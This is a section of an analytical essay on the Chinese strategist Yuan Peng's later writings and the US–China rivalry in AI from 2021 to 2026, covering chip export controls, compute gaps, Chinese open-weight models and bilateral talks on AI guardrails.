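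## Yuan's later statements and the AI contest, 2021 to 2026

The last known writings under Yuan's own name date from 2022. Early that year, he wrote in an assessment of international strategy that the world had changed since America last led it. President Biden had told allies that "America is back", but Yuan thought the world would slip from America's control if it could not keep up with the great changes. In a few decades, he added, American strategy's "biggest mistake may be seen as choosing China as an enemy". These remarks, which do not concern technology, appear in English in The New York Times' *Chinese Spy Agency Rising to Challenge the C.I.A* (2023).

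The word "choosing" is hard to reconcile with Yuan's 2020 essay, in which he expected American hostility whoever won the election, because a declining leading power tries to block its successor. If the hostility comes from America's position, it is hard to call it a mistake that a wiser president could have avoided. Yuan may have thought the pressure was strong but resistible. He may also have been writing partly for American scholars, some of whom considered him a coolheaded observer of Washington.

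His other known publication of 2022 is about comprehensive national security. In Yuan (2022), *关于中国特色国家安全道路的战略思考* ("Strategic reflections on the path of national security with Chinese characteristics"), he treats the security of the people, political security and the supremacy of national interests as an indivisible whole. He wants China to coordinate development with security, much as he did at the end of the 2020 essay. He sees the fundamental task as following Xi's doctrine and its "ten upholds", a list of principles Xi gave the Politburo in December 2020. One of the ten is that officials should get better at using science and technology to protect national security.

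The doctrine predates Yuan's time as president of CICIR, though he sometimes gets credit for developing it. The New York Times more cautiously calls him a champion of it. A passage on technological security in the party's April 2022 national security handbook is the source for the Center for Strategic Translation's *safeguard technological security*. The party wrote that passage, so it isn't evidence of Yuan's own views.

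### Yuan Yikun

According to The New York Times, Yuan appeared in early 2023 as a vice minister of state security under a new name, Yuan Yikun. Hong Kong media had reported the same that February. CICIR listed a new president, Yang Mingjie, who had run an institute of Taiwan studies. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis* traces this to an undated post on CICIR's website and adds that Chinese intelligence bodies don't normally announce such changes. Yang's appointment supports the report that Yuan had left CICIR but doesn't show where he went.

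If the reports are right, he joined a ministry whose influence was growing. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) describes the ministry as more visible and prominent under Xi. In October 2022 the previous minister, Chen Wenqing, had entered the Politburo, the first spy chief to do so in decades.

No public text by Yuan about AI is known under either name. This absence is weak evidence about what he thinks, because a vice minister of an intelligence service would write mostly for readers inside the government.

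More is known about the ministry's own interest in AI. During the pandemic, its officers complained to contractors that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were not good enough. They wanted an AI program that would instantly compile a file on any person of interest from car number plates, phone data and contacts, to help them pick targets and find their weaknesses. The New York Times saw memos of the meetings, and American officials told the newspaper that the ministry now has such a system. In this case, there was some basis for the American complaints about "digital surveillance" that Yuan had suggested in 2020 were a tactic in the rivalry.

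In September 2023 the new minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that other countries still controlled "core technologies" and that self-reliance was urgent. He was more direct than Yuan, who had mentioned only unnamed "bottlenecks".

### The party's wording since 2022

In his report to the party congress of October 2022, Xi said that the great changes were accelerating, a new scientific and technological revolution was developing in depth, and the balance of power was adjusting profoundly, all of which gave China new strategic opportunities. He then listed troubles, including the pandemic, protectionism, a weak world economy and local conflicts. Chen Mingkun (2024) quotes the passage in *海外学者对世界百年未有之大变局下中国角色的认知* ("Overseas scholars' perceptions of China's role amid the great changes").

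Xi's sentence lists the technological revolution and the shift of power one after the other, as Yuan had done with his four revolutions in 2016, without saying that the technological revolution causes the shift. Readers who believe with Jin Canrong that inventors come to rule the world can find support for their view in it, as can readers who think economic growth matters more. The grammar may be deliberately loose, since the sentence has to serve the whole party.

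By 2025 the leadership was naming AI directly. In April Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading the new revolution, and he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. In May *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's national security in the new era") (State Council Information Office, 2025) listed the safety and reliability of emerging fields among the tasks of national security, in the same chapter as the party's hold on power and China's territorial integrity. In August the government published its "AI plus" plan to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan's stated aims include "new quality productive forces", a phrase of Xi's that updates the Marxist idea of productive forces.

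Chinese leaders treat AI as a source of growth, a possible danger and a field in which foreigners can hurt China. Yuan's 2020 pairing of development with security would fit this policy easily, but so would the work of many other Chinese writers.

### Export controls

Yuan forecast in 2020 that the rivalry would outlast Trump's defeat and that Washington would speed up technological decoupling. Both forecasts soon proved right. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. Japan later tightened its own rules, as did the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

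The reasons American officials gave only partly match Yuan's. He had expected the United States to act because China's model of development and government threatened liberal democracy. They mainly cited weapons and military planning, though they also mentioned human rights abuses, which is closer to the dispute over surveillance that he predicted.

American policy then became less consistent about holding China back. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, one of the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the rules, but it reversed the decision in July. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the American government got 25% of the proceeds.

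By September 2025 the Chinese authorities, too, had begun to turn away American chips, rejecting Nvidia's reduced versions. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets officials, notes this with satisfaction in *China's AI Strategy*. He thinks Washington designed its sanctions badly and so pushed China into building an entire supply chain of its own. He calls the position a strategic stalemate and expects a Chinese "counterattack" in chips within five years. Yuan had foreseen that China would respond to American pressure by deepening the Belt and Road, but not that Beijing would refuse chips Washington was willing to sell.

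### Chips and models in 2026

Di's claim about the new supply chain is half right. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. A few years earlier, Chinese developers had relied heavily on Nvidia. But answering users' requests with a finished model is easier than training a leading one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek's statement doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training.

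China's larger problem is quantity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

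Comparing two data centres can mislead, because a country might spread its chips over many smaller sites. For national totals, Cai Cuihong (2025), in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), cites a Federal Reserve report of October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's advanced AI computing power at about 74%, China's at about 14% and the European Union's at 4.8%. The American lead over China is therefore roughly five to one nationally, compared with fourteen to one for the two data centres. American private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion, nearly twelve times China's. China has the most AI patents, about 60% of the world total, but other researchers cite American patents far more often.

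The gap is much narrower in the models themselves. The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, first among open-weight models on one independent index. The true gap may be wider, since Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models than they have released.

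China has a fifth of the computing power but is only months behind, probably partly because it is easier to follow when the leader has shown what works. Di credits clever algorithms, which Chinese engineers developed because they were short of chips. He also credits an inborn Chinese gift for mathematics, and his evidence for this is photographs of olympiad winners and AI research teams.

These figures fit Yuan's description of China in 2020 as large but not yet strong, rising fast but facing bottlenecks. They fit poorly with his claim that China's advantage lay in central command and the state's ability to organise people through their phones. Private companies built the Chinese models that now compete with American ones, with state support but without anything like a health code. The United States, whose democracy he expected to struggle with the new technology, has produced the leading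 models.

### Rivals who depend on each other

Yuan's first reason for doubting a new Cold War was that the two countries' interests were too closely connected. Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a similar case about AI. The "Thucydides trap" of the title is the American political scientist Graham Allison's theory that war often results when a rising power frightens an established one. Cai argues that AI strengthens some causes of such wars and weakens others.

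Four things make the trap more dangerous. Progress in AI can change the balance of power within years, whereas industrial change took decades. The Americans fear that they will soon lose their lead, and the Chinese fear that export controls will soon lock them permanently into second place. Most AI has military uses, so ordinary commercial progress looks threatening. And neither side can easily tell how capable the other's models are, and sometimes even the makers can't.

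The New York Times gives an example of this last problem from chipmaking. In 2022 a Canadian firm, TechInsights, found that China's leading chipmaker had produced a seven-nanometre chip. One adviser on Chinese technology said this surprised the American government, but an American official said the intelligence agencies had already judged the company capable of it. Both countries' intelligence services are hurrying to measure technological strength, which they can't count directly. Under President Biden the CIA set up centres for China and for technology. Its deputy director, David Cohen, admitted that it had been counting tanks for much longer than it had been studying semiconductors or algorithms.

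But Cai also describes three ties that hold the rivals together. The first is the supply chain, in which American designers, Dutch machines, Taiwanese and Korean factories and Chinese customers all depend on one another. The second is shared danger, from cyberattacks to the loss of control over AI systems, which no country can deal with alone. The third is the community of researchers and programmers who keep sharing code and papers whatever their governments do. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争) and concludes that competition will continue but need not end in war.

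The argument about supply chains is the weakest of the three. Cai cites Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists who showed that a country controlling a key point in a network can use it as a weapon. The United States and its allies control more than 90% of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and they have used that control as a weapon. This lopsided dependence may restrain China more than it restrains the United States. It also gives China a reason to become less dependent, and Cai advises the government to develop its own chips and models. If China succeeds, it will remove one of the ties that Cai relies on to keep the peace.

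The evidence for shared danger is stronger. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of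 America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

These talks fit Yuan's arms race comparison in a way he could not have known, because the Cold War rivals also ended up negotiating. His essay does not discuss limits on the race. The agreement is very limited so far, since one American official is the only source for the sole commitment from Shenzhen with any military content.

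### The countries in between

Yuan expected two economic circles to form, without a complete break between them. Di wants China to make its own circle in AI as large as possible. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di thinks the country whose AI gathers data and revenue from them will improve its AI fastest and win.

He would use state subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to get Chinese AI into these countries, at a loss if necessary. His list of products includes driverless cars, household robots, surgical systems and systems for military operations. He compares the plan to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. The plan starts with free, open models, which are meant to draw foreign developers to the Chinese side.

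Moonshot's position among open-weight models suggests that Di's plan has some basis. But he claimed that Chinese companies all choose openness, and that is no longer true. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. Companies that need income may not want to give away their best work to serve national strategy. Free models also earn nothing directly and, once downloaded, need not send any data back to China, so they may not bring in the income and data that Di thinks will decide the contest.

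He was also too dismissive of the Americans. In 2025 he doubted that AI would ever reach the general superiority American companies hoped for, and he repeated reports that programmers worked more slowly with it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading American laboratories. If general models keep improving at this rate, the practical, industry-by-industry approach that Di admires in China could prove slower.

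Washington is also paying attention to these countries. In her introduction to the English translation of Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, describes an American shift in 2025 from tightening controls on computing power to spreading American AI abroad. She wonders whether the new policy might accidentally help the Chinese competition it is supposed to contain. A government choosing between two eager suppliers doesn't have to join either circle and can, for example, run a Chinese model on American chips.

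Yuan's forecasts about the rest of the world have had mixed results. As he predicted, Russia did not join the United States against China. But relations between China and Europe, which he had called the best ever, collapsed within a year, when the two sides imposed sanctions on each other over Xinjiang in March 2021. America's alliances, which he thought had weakened, were strong enough to bring the Dutch and the Japanese into the chip controls. He also expected high technology to be the central issue of world politics. It has been central between Washington and Beijing, but from February 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine took up much of the world's attention.

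Yuan's flat denial that there would be "two poles" looks doubtful for AI. The United States and China together have about 88% of the world's advanced computing power, according to the Federal Reserve's figures. These figures don't refute Yuan, because he was writing about national power as a whole, in which India, Russia and Europe count for much more. But they suggest that the technology he thought would dominate world politics is more concentrated in two countries than he predicted overall power would be.
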